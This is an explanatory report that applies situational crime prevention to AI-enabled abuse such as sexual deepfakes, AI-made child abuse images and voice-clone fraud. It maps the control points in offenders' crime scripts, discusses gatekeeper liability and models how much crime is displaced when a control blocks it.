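# Where to place controls against AI-enabled abuse: the evidence from situational crime prevention

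## What is situational crime prevention, and how does it apply to AI-enabled abuse?

Situational crime prevention is a branch of criminology that tries to reduce crime by changing the circumstances in which people commit it, with little attempt to change the offenders themselves. Its practitioners take one specific offence at a time, ask what makes it easy, safe, rewarding or excusable, and change those conditions. Steering locks and car park cameras are both situational measures. The criminologist Ronald Clarke did much to develop the approach while directing the British government's criminological research department.

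AI-enabled abuse is crime, or serious mistreatment of people, in which an AI system does part of the offender's work. It includes sexual deepfakes, which are fake nude or sexual images of real adults made or shared without their consent. It also includes AI-made images of child sexual abuse, fraud in which the criminal impersonates someone with a cloned voice or fake video, and cybercrime in which a model helps write malicious software or messages that lure victims. Some of this abuse is still legal in some places. Hammocks, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution*, give making intimate images with AI as an example of offending that lawmakers have yet to criminalise. However, Maras, in *AI crime*, points out that sexual deepfakes are illegal wherever the law already treats image-based sexual abuse as a crime.

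An offender who does any of these things relies on services that other people run, such as a model, a website, a payment account or a telephone line. Each service is a control point, meaning a party or system that the offence passes through and that could block or hinder it. Situational prevention helps to find these points and consider what a control at each would do.

### How common the abuse is

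Maras writes that "we don't really know" how pervasive AI crime is. Countries have no shared categories for it and no standard way of recording it, so most information comes from court cases, government press releases and the news. Even in individual cases, it can be hard to confirm that AI was used. Some fraud victims have told police that they heard a relative screaming for help on the phone, and investigators suspected a cloned voice but could not confirm it.

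The firmest count of AI-enabled abuse is of child sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation (2026), a British charity that finds these images online and works to get them removed, identified 6,310 AI-made ones in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. The count covers only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), although the charity reports that video is growing too. Because the count includes only images that analysts found, it will also rise if they search harder.

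For fraud, the FBI published its first tally of AI-related complaints in 2026. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses during 2025, or about $40,000 per complaint and roughly 4% of all the online crime losses the bureau recorded. This is the best available figure for AI-assisted impersonation, but it is a poor measure of it. About $632 million of the losses came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and some of those may not have involved impersonating a real person. The FBI separately reports losses to criminals who pose as government officials ($797.9 million in 2025), but that figure covers all methods, with or without AI. The bureau warned that its AI figures could be too low. They are based on complaints that mention AI, and a victim completely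 fooled by a cloned voice has no reason to mention it.

Sexual deepfakes of adults and AI-assisted cybercrime have no comparable official count, and for them Maras's answer has to stand.

### Closed, open-weight and fine-tuned models

Which controls are possible depends a good deal on how the offender gets access to the AI. An AI model is stored as files of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted in training until the model produces useful text, pictures or sound. A closed model's files stay on the computers of the developer or a partner, and users reach the model only through a service, whose operator can refuse a request, log it or shut the account. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files, run them at home and alter them without any further involvement from the developer. One common alteration is fine-tuning, extra training for a narrower purpose such as reproducing a particular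 person's face. People publish and download fine-tuned models on sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. Many offenders never use a model directly, but instead use a nudify tool, an app or website that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. In cybercrime, Maras describes a trade in "dark AI" that began with cracked versions of legitimate models and by 2025 included products such as Xanthorox, which purportedly runs its own model on private servers where outsiders would struggle to trace it or take it down.

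### How the theory works

The College of Policing (2022), the professional body for police in England and Wales, traces situational prevention to two theories. One is the rational choice theory of Derek Cornish and Clarke, which holds that a potential offender decides whether and how to commit an offence by weighing the likely reward against the effort and the risk. The decision depends on how the offender perceives these factors, and it can be quick and mistaken.

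Hammocks and colleagues describe how British car thieves changed their methods as car security changed, though they wanted the same cars throughout. Electronic immobilisers made it hard to drive a car away without its key, so thieves began to fish for keys through letterboxes with a hook or magnet on a pole. When manufacturers later introduced keyless entry, thieves turned to cheap devices that relay the signal from a key fob inside the house. Hammocks and colleagues add that a change in effort, risk or reward alone can be enough to make offenders switch.

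The other theory is Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson's routine activities theory, which holds that a crime occurs only when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. Cohen and Felson used it to explain why burglary rose in the United States during prosperous decades. More homes were empty during the day, and they held more goods that a thief could carry. Crime could therefore rise without an increase in the number of people inclined to commit it.

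Felson and another criminologist, John Eck, later worked out who is in a position to interrupt an offence. They distinguished three kinds of controller:

- A handler has some personal hold over the offender. The parents of a boy who makes fake nudes of a classmate are handlers, and so is his head teacher.
- A guardian protects the target. A bank clerk who questions a pensioner's sudden transfer is acting as one.
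- A place manager runs the place where offender and target come together. Offline this might be a landlord or the owner of a bar. Online it is whoever operates the forum, the app or the AI service.

Controllers do not always try to prevent crime. Criminologists use the term super-controller for a body that can make them do so, such as a regulator, a court or a card network.

In this scheme, AI is a new tool for the offender. Hammocks and colleagues argue that entirely new types of crime very rarely appear and that it is the method that changes. Child abuse material made by a model, for example, is still child abuse material. Following the criminologist Paul Ekblom, they treat an opportunity as a product of both the surroundings and the offender's tools, skills and knowledge. A new tool can therefore let offenders exploit an opportunity that went unused for years. Ordinary photographs of women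 have been on social media for two decades, but until recently a man needed some editing skill to turn one into convincing pornography. The paper is theoretical and illustrates its scheme with past cases without testing it, but its argument about new tools and existing opportunities is convincing.

### The five strategies

Cornish and Clarke sorted the measures into 25 techniques, five under each of five strategies. Three strategies, raising the effort, raising the risk and cutting the rewards, come directly from rational choice theory. A fourth, removing excuses, works on offenders who tell themselves that their actions are not really wrong. Cornish and Clarke added the fifth, reducing provocations, in 2003, after the psychologist Richard Wortley objected that situations can prompt offending as well as permit it.

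| Strategy | A physical example | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the effort | Carmakers fit immobilisers. | A developer trains an image model to refuse to undress the person in a photograph. |
| Raise the risk | A car park owner installs cameras. | An AI service verifies its users' identities and keeps logs that police can obtain. |
| Cut the rewards | Banks issue cards that are useless in a shop without the PIN. | A platform uses hash matching, which recognises a known image by a short digital fingerprint, to stop people posting it again. |
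| Reduce provocations | A stadium seats rival fans apart. | A forum closes threads in which members egg each other on to make fakes of a named woman. |
| Remove excuses | A roadside display shows drivers their own speed. | An app warns anyone who uploads a stranger's photograph that a sexual fake of that person may be a crime. |

The categories overlap. Identity checks raise both the effort and the risk of offending, and a refusal from a model may also remind the user that the request was wrong. A measure's inclusion in the table does not mean that it works for long. After banks introduced PINs, fraudsters turned to online purchases, which did not require one. Criminologists call this displacement.

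None of these ten measures requires the potential victim to do anything. Many other situational measures do, such as locking the back door or hanging up on a caller and ringing back. Critics of the approach use the term "responsibilization" for the tendency to hand the work of prevention to individuals, communities and firms. Some controls require both a company to supply the means and the victim to use them.

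### Caller identification in New Jersey

In the late 1980s, New Jersey Bell introduced a control of that mixed kind, a telephone service that could identify the number behind an incoming call. Clarke (1990) studied its effects in *Deterring Obscene Phone Callers*.

About 15% of households in a New Jersey Bell poll had received at least one obscene call in the previous year. The callers were anonymous, but in persistent cases the phone company could attach a device called a trap to the victim's line and compare the numbers it recorded with the victim's log of calls. This was slow and expensive, and it seldom ended in court. Customers across the Bell system reported 52,334 abusive calls in October 1967, and 78 of those calls led to convictions.

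The new technology came in two forms. Caller-ID showed the incoming number on a display unit, which cost the customer about $70 plus $6.50 a month. Call Trace needed no equipment; after an abusive call, the customer dialled a code and paid a dollar, and the company recorded the number for the authorities without revealing it to the customer. The company had built the capacity for both services into its exchanges, but victims still had to buy Caller-ID or activate Call Trace, and the police usually wanted three to five successful traces before they would open a case.

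In a Hudson County trial, fewer than 1% of customers took Caller-ID in its first six months, yet the number of traps fell by a third. One explanation is that callers could not tell who had the display. Clarke was cautious, because callers might soon learn how small the risk was. British drivers had done much the same after the breathalyser arrived, when drunken driving dropped sharply and then rose again. Demand for traps in the rest of New Jersey had also risen by more than half during the trial, which looked like displacement.

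Clarke therefore compared June to September 1989 with the same months of 1988, in 57 exchange areas that had the technology and 155 that did not. Traps fell by about 70% in the 57 areas, but much of that drop came from the company opening Call Trace cases instead, which rose from around 10 a month to around 300. The complaints on which the company acted, by either method, fell by about 25% in these areas, compared with about 4% in the other 155. The 25% is a slight underestimate because six of the 57 areas already had the technology in 1988. Clarke ruled out displacement to the areas without the technology because complaints did not rise there.

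However, the fall was in the number of cases the company handled, which Clarke says does not prove that the number of calls fell. Instead of setting a trap, staff may have told complainants to buy Caller-ID. Customers may also have traced a call, felt reassured and taken it no further; they used Call Trace 23,728 times in October 1989 alone. Only about 15% of requests for traps concerned obscene calls, and the rest concerned threats, harassment, silent calls and similar problems. Clarke wanted a survey of customers in both sets of areas, which would have settled the matter. The study is suggestive evidence that a change to a network can discourage its abusers.

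Caller-ID could also harm people who had done nothing wrong, by exposing the number of a women's refuge or discouraging someone from ringing a hotline. Pennsylvania's regulator responded in November 1989 by requiring that callers at special risk be able to block the display. Clarke noted that a more radical solution was to offer only Call Trace, which did not show customers the caller's number. The telephone companies resisted because they stood to lose revenue and believed the public wanted Caller-ID.

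### The objection that it ignores causes

Situational prevention has had critics from the start, and *The Ideological and Theoretical Positionality of Situational Crime Prevention in Criminology* (2024) calls it one of criminology's more misunderstood perspectives. Critics have long complained that it treats symptoms. A man who wants to humiliate a former girlfriend still wants to after a nudify tool blocks his request, and nothing in the table above addresses misogyny, greed or poverty.

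Defenders reply that one can prevent an offence without knowing why people commit it. In the New Jersey study, for example, Clarke could say very little about what drives obscene callers, because most research on them used tiny samples of men in treatment. He only needed to assume that many of the calls were opportunistic and came from home or office telephones, whose numbers a network could identify.

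The reply seems right as far as it goes. It does not imply that causes are unimportant or that work on them is wasted, and a government can fund that work and regulate nudify tools in the same year. But it depends on the assumption about opportunism. Clarke's standard definition of the approach requires a measure to change the calculation for a wide range of offenders, not all of them, and a determined person with an open-weight model on a home computer may well be outside that range. The reply also doesn't address what kind of society so much checking and logging would produce. In his introduction to a collection of case studies, Clarke acknowledges moral and political questions about "the kind of society in which we wish to live", then suggests that the choice may be illusory because social change has already happened and attitudes have yet to catch up. That is unlikely to satisfy someone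 who objects to identity checks on an AI service.

### Applying it to crimes that are still emerging

Shane Johnson, a crime scientist at University College London (UCL), argues for applying the approach to future crimes. In *Identifying and preventing future forms of crimes using situational crime prevention*, Johnson (2024) observes that traditional crime has been falling in most countries while new technology creates new opportunities for crime, and that online fraud and related offences in the UK are as numerous as traditional ones. Academics, police and governments have, in Johnson's view, been reactive both in noticing new kinds of offending and in devising responses. Johnson instead proposes using futures thinking, the systematic study of what may be coming, to identify opportunities for crime, and applies it to online fraud, crimes involving AI and crime in the metaverse (shared virtual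 worlds).

Such foresight can work. Greatrix's *AI enabled future crime* describes a 2020 exercise in which UCL researchers ranked twenty possible AI-enabled crimes and judged fake audio and video the most worrying.

Hammocks, Johnson and colleagues have since suggested how to do this more methodically. Police in the UK already record how each crime was carried out, and small changes in method that persist from month to month would give early warning of a new opportunity. When a new tool drives the change, as with AI, they recommend monitoring the tools themselves and designing out the opportunity before offenders take it up. They also propose reviewing past changes in crime to see which of the five strategies countered which kind of change. That review has yet to be done, and *Using Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) to Prevent Cybercrimes* (Ho, 2024) found little research on the approach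 even for ordinary cybercrime.

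## Which companies and people does an AI-enabled offence pass through?

Criminologists find the control points for an offence by writing out its crime script, the sequence of steps an offender must complete, from preparation to profit or escape. The method dates from 1994, when Cornish, in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, borrowed the idea of a script from cognitive science. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had suggested that people know what to do in a restaurant because they have a mental script for it: go in, wait for a table, order, eat, pay, leave. Cornish thought that practised offenders work in much the same way. A subway mugger, for example, prepares elsewhere, enters the station, waits for the right conditions, closes in on a victim, takes the money and gets away.

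Writing the script down helps because people tend to concentrate on the part of a crime that concerns their own job. In Cornish's example of professional car theft, the police paid most attention to how thieves disguise a stolen car, which matters for detection, and were less systematic about collecting facts that might prevent the theft. An AI company will probably think first about prompts, and a bank about transfers. With all the steps written down, one can match each possible measure to the step it would interrupt and see which steps have none.

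Cornish insisted that a script should describe one specific kind of crime. Joyriders and gangs that export cars steal them in different ways, so a measure that stops one may not stop the other. But Cornish accepted that several crimes can share a step, and a single measure there might work against all of them. Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, later objected that the psychology behind crime scripts was unclear and too narrow for the ways researchers were using them. That objection matters much less for a list of the companies an offender has to deal with than for a theory of how offenders think.

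### Making and sharing a fake nude

Suppose that a man with no technical skill wants a fake nude of a woman he knows.

| Step | Who could intervene |
|---|---|
| He looks for a nudify tool. | Search engines, platforms that carry the tool's adverts, app stores, moderators of forums where people recommend tools |
| He opens an account. | The tool's operator, the company whose sign-on button he uses |
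| He pays. | Card networks, payment companies, cryptocurrency exchanges |
| He gets a photograph of her. | The social network that holds it, the woman herself if she limits who can see it |
| The tool makes the image. | The tool's operator, the developer of the model behind it, the companies that host them |
| He shares the image. | Social networks, messaging services, the friends who receive it |
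| Other people save and repost it. | Platforms that use hash matching, search engines, police |

A parent, teacher or friend could also stop him at any step, if they found out in time.

Most of the companies in the table did not set out to help anyone make fake nudes. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites an audit of 85 nudify websites by the publication Indicator. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites, and 53 let users sign in through Google. These companies have plenty of other business and could refuse to serve nudify sites.

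The tool's operator is in a different position because it controls the step that creates the image and earns money by fulfilling requests. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) criticises official safety advice for overlooking this. Much of the advice concerns text filters, which work only if the request is written and the company wants to block abusive ones. A nudify tool may need only a photograph, and its maker built it to produce these images. The developer of the underlying model might be more willing to act, but operators do not disclose which models they use, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that has traced the tools back to their models.

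Labelling the image as fake does not help much either. Many of these images already carry a watermark or caption saying they are AI-generated, and Ding and Suresh point out that the woman can suffer the same distress and damage to her reputation regardless. A voice-clone scam, by contrast, fails as soon as the victim realises the voice is fake.

Some offenders skip most of this script. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts over 41 days from a 4chan board where people upload photographs and anonymous users turn them into sexual images. They identified 24,105 AI-made images and videos. Detection software attributed about 42% of the images to the open-weight Stable Diffusion family, and Wan, another open model, accounted for about two thirds of the videos. The board is non-commercial, so a man who gets an image there need not open an account with a nudify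 site or pay anyone, and controls at those points would miss him. He does depend on a fairly small group of producers, though. The busiest producer made 780 items, about 3% of the total, which suggests that a few individuals may be as important a control point here as any company.

### Cloning a voice or selling a false investment

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) divides fraud into six stages: planning, gathering information about targets, falsification (creating a false identity, website or document), engaging the victim, evading detection, and scaling up to reach more people. The researchers made the list to test how chatbots help criminals, so it does not cover which companies are present, and it treats the victim's payment as part of engagement. A list for prevention needs separate stages for the money,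 because different companies handle it.

The table compares a call in which a criminal imitates a relative's voice with a scam that offers a false investment, perhaps using a fake video of a celebrity endorsing it.

| Step | Who could intervene in a voice-clone call | Who could intervene in an investment scam |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Social networks and data brokers that hold personal information | Advertising platforms and social networks that show people the offer |
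| Creating the false identity | Voice-cloning services, model developers | Developers of video and image models, web hosts, domain name companies |
| Making contact | Telephone companies, messaging services | Social networks, messaging services |
| Winning the victim's trust | The real relative, other people in the household | Friends and family, financial regulators that publish warnings |
| Taking the payment | The victim's bank | The victim's bank, cryptocurrency exchanges |
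| Moving the money on | The receiving bank, exchanges, police | The receiving bank, exchanges, police |

The two scams involve different companies at the start but much the same ones at the end. Payment is therefore the kind of shared step that Cornish thought might justify a common measure, and a bank can stop a suspicious transfer without knowing whether the criminal used AI. But by the time of payment, the deception has already succeeded, so the bank is dealing with a genuine customer who wants to send the money and may resent being questioned.

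Fraud and fake nudes also differ in when the harm occurs. A fraud victim loses the money only at the payment step, so a control near the end of the script can still prevent the whole loss. With a fake nude, the abuse begins when the tool makes the image and gets worse when the man shares it. A platform that removes the image the next day limits the harm but is too late to prevent the offence. A fraud victim also has to answer the call and approve the payment, and could refuse, whereas the woman in a fake nude may have had no part in the offence.

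### Eleven technologies and five state laws

Ding and colleagues have produced a more general map for sexual deepfakes. It has 11 categories of technology, grouped under five roles:

- Creation covers training datasets, generative AI models, and the interfaces through which people use the models, such as nudify apps and chatbots.
- Distribution has one category, the channels on which people share the images, from mainstream social networks to dedicated deepfake sites.
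- Proliferation and discovery covers communities where people teach each other to make deepfakes, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores.
- Infrastructural support covers developer platforms, where people store and share code and models, and critical service providers, which supply hosting, domain names and sign-on.
- Monetization has one category, payment processors.

They drew on more than a hundred sources, including research, journalism and platform rules, and concentrated on technologies whose role they could establish from several sources. The map helps separate things that share a name. Grok, for instance, is both a model and a chatbot, and it could post images directly to X, a distribution channel. But the map does not measure how many images pass through each category, so one cannot use it alone to decide where a control would have the most effect. It also covers only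 technologies, so it leaves out people such as the teacher or the friend.

Its authors then used it to sort legislation. They took a tracker kept by the advocacy group Public Citizen, as it stood on 7 May 2026, and read 63 laws on intimate deepfakes from 44 US states. The vast majority target individuals who make, solicit or spread the images. Only five, about 8%, explicitly target technology companies or others who supply the technology:

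- California requires social media platforms to give users a way to report the images.
- New York lets victims seek a court order that makes a website remove them.
- Tennessee makes it an offence to knowingly produce, distribute or possess software designed to create such material.
- Arkansas lets its attorney general sue a provider or developer whose image generator someone used to make a deepfake, if it lacked reasonable safeguards.
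- Texas makes it an offence for an individual to create an intimate deepfake. The passage that Ding and colleagues quote about technology companies is an exemption for providers and developers of publicly accessible AI software.

The Tennessee and Arkansas laws look similar but would apply to different companies. Someone who builds a nudify app that nobody uses could be covered by Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. Minnesota passed a ban on nudify services on the day of the count, too late to be included. The federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove reported images.

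The count is a reasonable guide to the text of state laws. It may understate how far the laws reach, because several of them punish whoever "creates" an image without saying whether that could include the company that supplied the model. It also does not cover enforcement. Federal law may explain part of the gap. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) describes Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act as shielding online services from liability for failing to act on unlawful content, even after someone has notified them. That leaves states less room to regulate platforms, though it is less clear that Section 230 protects a company whose own model makes the image.

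### Who can make a company act

Police were dealing with reluctant controllers long before AI. In the early 1990s, Rana Sampson, a crime consultant, noticed that officers often solved a stubborn problem by finding someone with influence over the landlord or manager who was ignoring it. *Super Controllers* (Sampson and Eck, 2008) describes one case in which an officer in Oakland, California, sued Motel 6's corporate office to make it change its policies, so that the manager of its Oakland motel would put a stop to the drug dealing and prostitution there.

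The corporate office was the super-controller in this case. Sampson and Eck list ten types of super-controller, including the news media and financial institutions. An insurer, for example, might threaten to raise a car rental company's premiums unless the company does more to prevent theft. *Super Controllers and Crime Prevention* (Sampson, Eck and Dunham, 2010) developed the idea to explain why prevention succeeds or fails. Controllers respond to incentives, many of which are set by super-controllers.

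By definition, a super-controller affects crime only through a controller. The same company can act as either. A payment company that refuses to serve a nudify site is acting as a controller of its own service. If it threatens to close a model-sharing site's account unless the site removes certain models, it is acting as a super-controller, and the result depends on what the site does. Pressure can pass through a chain of several organisations. In 2025, for example, 47 state attorneys general wrote to search and payment companies, urging them to act against deepfake tools and their sellers.

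A letter is mild pressure. The stronger form is legal liability, and Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose it on people who did not commit the misconduct but might have prevented it. Kraakman was interested in lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. Under what Kraakman called gatekeeper liability, such people face a penalty if they could have disrupted the misconduct by withholding their cooperation and failed to do so. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, gives Kraakman's four conditions and argues that they suit many disputes about the internet:

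1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
2. Private incentives for the gatekeeper to prevent it are missing or inadequate.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

AI-enabled abuse arguably meets the first condition, since many offenders are anonymous or abroad. Whether it meets the second depends on the company. A bank that has to refund its customers already has a reason to stop fraud, but an advertising platform earns money from a scammer's adverts until it removes them. The third condition is the hardest to meet. A web host can reliably stop serving a nudify site, but that prevents little if the operator can move to another host the same day.

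The fourth condition depends on what the gatekeeper has to do. Kraakman distinguished between bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, chaperones, who monitor and influence a client over a long relationship, and whistleblowers, who alert the authorities. A card network that refuses all nudify sites is a bouncer. An AI company that reviews users' conversations for signs of fraud is closer to a chaperone, a role that costs more and is far more intrusive.

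Laidlaw objects that the traditional theory treats the people who pass through the gate mainly as a source of misconduct and neglects their rights to privacy and free expression, although Kraakman did consider harm to innocent third parties. The objection has some force online, where a gatekeeper may control millions of people's access to ordinary communication, whereas an accountant who refuses to sign off a company's books does not stop anyone else from speaking.

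### Five tests of a control point

Kraakman's conditions and the crime scripts suggest five questions to ask about any proposed control point. The most obvious is how many offences pass through it. Nearly every scam that takes money by bank transfer passes through a bank, but the 4chan board shows that only some fake nudes involve a payment company.

A control is also easier to apply at a point that few companies run. Ding and Suresh refer to nearly 200 nudify programs, whose operators have strong reasons to avoid a regulator. Two companies served most of the sites in Indicator's audit, so a regulator could deal with those two instead of each site's operator.

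Those two companies may not pass the third test, however, which is being able to recognise the abuse. A web host can see that a site calls itself a nudify service, but it may not know what a general image editor does for a particular user. The operator of a closed model can inspect the request and the result, while the developer of an open-weight model sees neither. Even a company that can see the image may struggle to tell whether it is abusive. Any sexual image of a child is illegal, and Ding and Suresh note that police databases of known images exist for comparison. For images of adults, legality often depends on consent, which the picture doesn't show. A company could block requests for images of famous people on a list, but Cui and colleagues' classifier put about 56% of the material on the 4chan board outside the category of celebrities. That figure is approximate, because the classifier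 was right on 88 of 100 test images.

The fourth test is how easily offenders can replace whatever the control removes. Zittrain gives an example from music piracy. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software, but the decision had no practical effect on the use of such software. Newer systems often had no central service for a court to shut down, and open-weight models pose the same problem.

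The last test is how much the control would burden lawful users. Closing a nudify app deprives the public of very little because it has few lawful users, while a telephone network or cloud host has many. This test tends to conflict with the first two, because the large services that many offences pass through also carry most ordinary activity, and their operators often know least about any single user's purpose.

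### A simple model

Some of these tests can go into a formula:

Offences prevented = N × c × b × (1 − d)

Here N is the number of offences that would happen without the control, c is the share of those that pass through the control point, b is the share of c that the control blocks, and d is the share of blocked offences that offenders commit anyway by another route. The first test gives c, the third largely determines b, and the fourth largely determines d. The number of companies also affects b, because a control that needs 200 operators to cooperate will have gaps.

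A narrow control can prevent more offences than a broad one, as this example with invented numbers shows. Of 10,000 offences, the broad control covers 60% and blocks half of those, but 40% of the blocked offences go elsewhere. It therefore prevents 10,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1,800. The narrow control covers 30% and blocks 80% of those, and 20% of the blocked offences go elsewhere. It therefore prevents 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1,920.

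Its advantage is small. If displacement from the broad control were 36% instead of 40%, the two controls would prevent the same number, and at 35% the broad control would prevent more (1,950). Estimates of displacement are rarely accurate enough to settle a difference that small, so the formula is better for finding which assumption a proposal depends on than for ranking close proposals.

The formula also treats all offences as equal. A fake nude that a man keeps to himself counts the same as one he sends to the woman's whole school, and a displaced offence counts as a complete failure even if the new version does less harm. The formula also doesn't allow for change over time. Offenders learn, so b may fall and d may rise in the months after a control begins. A control can also discourage offences that never reach it, as Caller-ID may have done in New Jersey. A negative d could represent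 that diffusion of benefits, but someone would have to measure it.

A formula for a single control point also leaves out the combined effect of controls at different steps. Before displacement, the broad control blocks 3,000 offences and the narrow one 2,400, but together they would block fewer than 5,400 because both would block some of the same offences. If the two worked independently, they would block 4,680. An offender who avoids one control may also run into the other, which would reduce displacement. Cornish hoped that studies of failed crimes would help explain this cumulative effect.

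The formula also omits the harm to lawful users. Suppose the service with the broad control also receives a million lawful requests and wrongly refuses 1% of them. It would refuse 10,000 lawful requests to prevent 1,800 offences, or between five and six per offence. That might be tolerable if people lose only a picture edit, but much less so if a bank freezes the deposit on someone's house.

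## When one opportunity is blocked, does crime move elsewhere?

The formula for a control point includes d, the share of blocked offences that offenders commit anyway by another route. Criminologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly for burglary, theft and street crime. They have usually found that only part of the crime moves, although sceptics of situational prevention have often assumed that d is close to 1. But criminologists know far more about crime that moves to the next street than about crime that changes in other ways.

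### Six kinds of displacement

In 1976 the criminologist Thomas Reppetto described five ways blocked crime might shift: to another place, time, target, method or type of crime. Later writers added a sixth, in which new offenders take up the opportunity. The offline examples below come from a review by CREST Research, a British security research centre. The review, *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures*, covers studies published up to March 2021. The AI examples are hypothetical.

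| What changes | Offline example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Offenders move just outside the area that police patrol. | A user banned from one nudify site joins another. |
| Time | Offenders wait for a foot patrol that they think is temporary to end. | A scammer rings at the weekend, when a bank has fewer fraud staff. |
| Target | Householders mark their property, and burglars turn to businesses. | A man whose tool refuses pictures of celebrities picks a colleague. |
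| Method | Pirates change tactics when guardianship at sea improves. | A user refused by a closed model downloads an open-weight one. |
| Offence | Homes get security devices, and robbery and vehicle theft rise. | A blackmailer who cannot make fakes threatens to publish real pictures. |
| Offender | Rotterdam's port tightens security, and port employees start helping cocaine traffickers. | A forum bans its busiest image-maker, and other members take over the requests. |

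The kinds of displacement overlap. For example, a move from a closed model to an open-weight one could count as a change of both place and method. The distinctions are still useful because evaluators have to decide where to look for displaced crime.

### Why displacement is usually partial

Theories of crime differ on how much displacement to expect. If people offend because of a fixed disposition, blocking one opportunity changes the form of their offending but not the amount. Under routine activities theory, fewer suitable targets and more guardians should mean less crime overall. *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (Clarke and Weisburd, 1994) places rational choice theory between these extremes. Under that theory, offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, so they will switch only if another crime offers roughly the same benefits without a disproportionate increase in effort or risk.

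Clarke and Weisburd give the example of motorcycle theft in Germany, which fell after the government made riders wear helmets. A thief without a helmet was presumably easy to spot. Thefts of cars and bicycles did not rise substantially in response. Clarke and Weisburd suggest this was because neither offers the thrill of a motorcycle, cars are generally more secure, and bicycles are of limited use as transport.

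Offenders also differ in how hard they will look for an alternative. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, part of an American guide for police, says the main influences are the offender's motivation, familiarity with other places and methods, and the opportunities close at hand. Career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to switch than opportunists, but even they commit less crime while they learn a new method. If so, a man who lives off investment scams will probably find another technique, while a teenager who tried a nudify tool because he saw an advert may not bother. This is plausible, but as of 2014 hardly anyone had formally tested whether these factors predict displacement.

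Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars for a book published in 1984, and 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. These are only statements of intention, and a burglar who gives up for the day may try again later.

### How benefits can spread

A control can also reduce crime that it does not directly affect. Clarke and Weisburd called this diffusion of benefits and proposed two mechanisms for it, deterrence and discouragement.

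Deterrence spreads to unprotected targets when offenders overestimate their risk of arrest. A bus operator in the north of England put working cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on another three. Vandalism fell sharply across the fleet. The operator had taken one of the camera buses round local schools, and some well-publicised arrests of young vandals had followed, so children knew some buses had cameras but not which ones.

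A control can discourage offenders even at targets it doesn't protect if they conclude that the crime is no longer worth the effort, even when the risk of arrest has not changed. On one British housing estate, burglars were breaking into homes to empty coin-fed gas and electricity meters. A prevention project replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, but burglary fell across the estate. One likely reason is that burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of coins, although the project also included other measures.

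Deterrence may fade if it depends on offenders overestimating their risk, as Clarke warned about Caller-ID. Diffusion is also easy to confuse with a general fall in crime. After London Underground installed cameras at some stations, thefts and robberies also fell at nearby stations without them. Researchers at the time treated this as a coincidence, but Clarke and Weisburd think it could have been diffusion. If it was, using the nearby stations as a comparison group would underestimate the cameras' effect.

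### What the reviews found

The main review of situational measures is by Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. They started with more than 200 evaluations, of which 102 provided some way to check for displacement or diffusion. Many of these contained several checks, for example on different areas or types of crime, which made 574 observations in all. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion in 27%. The breakdown by type, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reproduces, covers 572 observations:

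| Kind | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

The 26% figure is the share of checks that found any displacement, whether a little or a lot. It doesn't measure the share of crimes that moved, so it is not an estimate of d. Only 13 of the studies had enough data to compare the crime that moved nearby with the crime prevented. In those studies, displacement tended to be smaller than the reduction in the treated area, so the measures still prevented some crime on average.

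The review found diffusion as common as displacement overall, as people often report, but only because of the results for place. Across the other four kinds, displacement appeared in 84 of 300 observations (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). These four kinds matter most when an offender can change tools without going anywhere. Displacement was also more common for targets (33%) than for places (23%), but with only 80 observations of targets, the gap could be due to chance.

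The quality of the underlying studies is another problem. Two reviewers coded each observation independently, but they recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The centre's appendix *About the Data Presented in Table 1* notes that many studies had designs too weak for a confident answer, and that a few reported an effect without giving any data.

Other reviews have reached broadly similar conclusions:

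- John Eck's 1993 review covered 33 studies, and only three found a substantial amount of displacement.
- René Hesseling's 1994 review covered 55, of which 40% found none at all.
- Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) reviewed police work concentrated on small areas, such as patrols of crime hot spots, and combined the results of 16 studies. Crime fell significantly in the targeted areas without rising significantly nearby, where diffusion was the likelier outcome.
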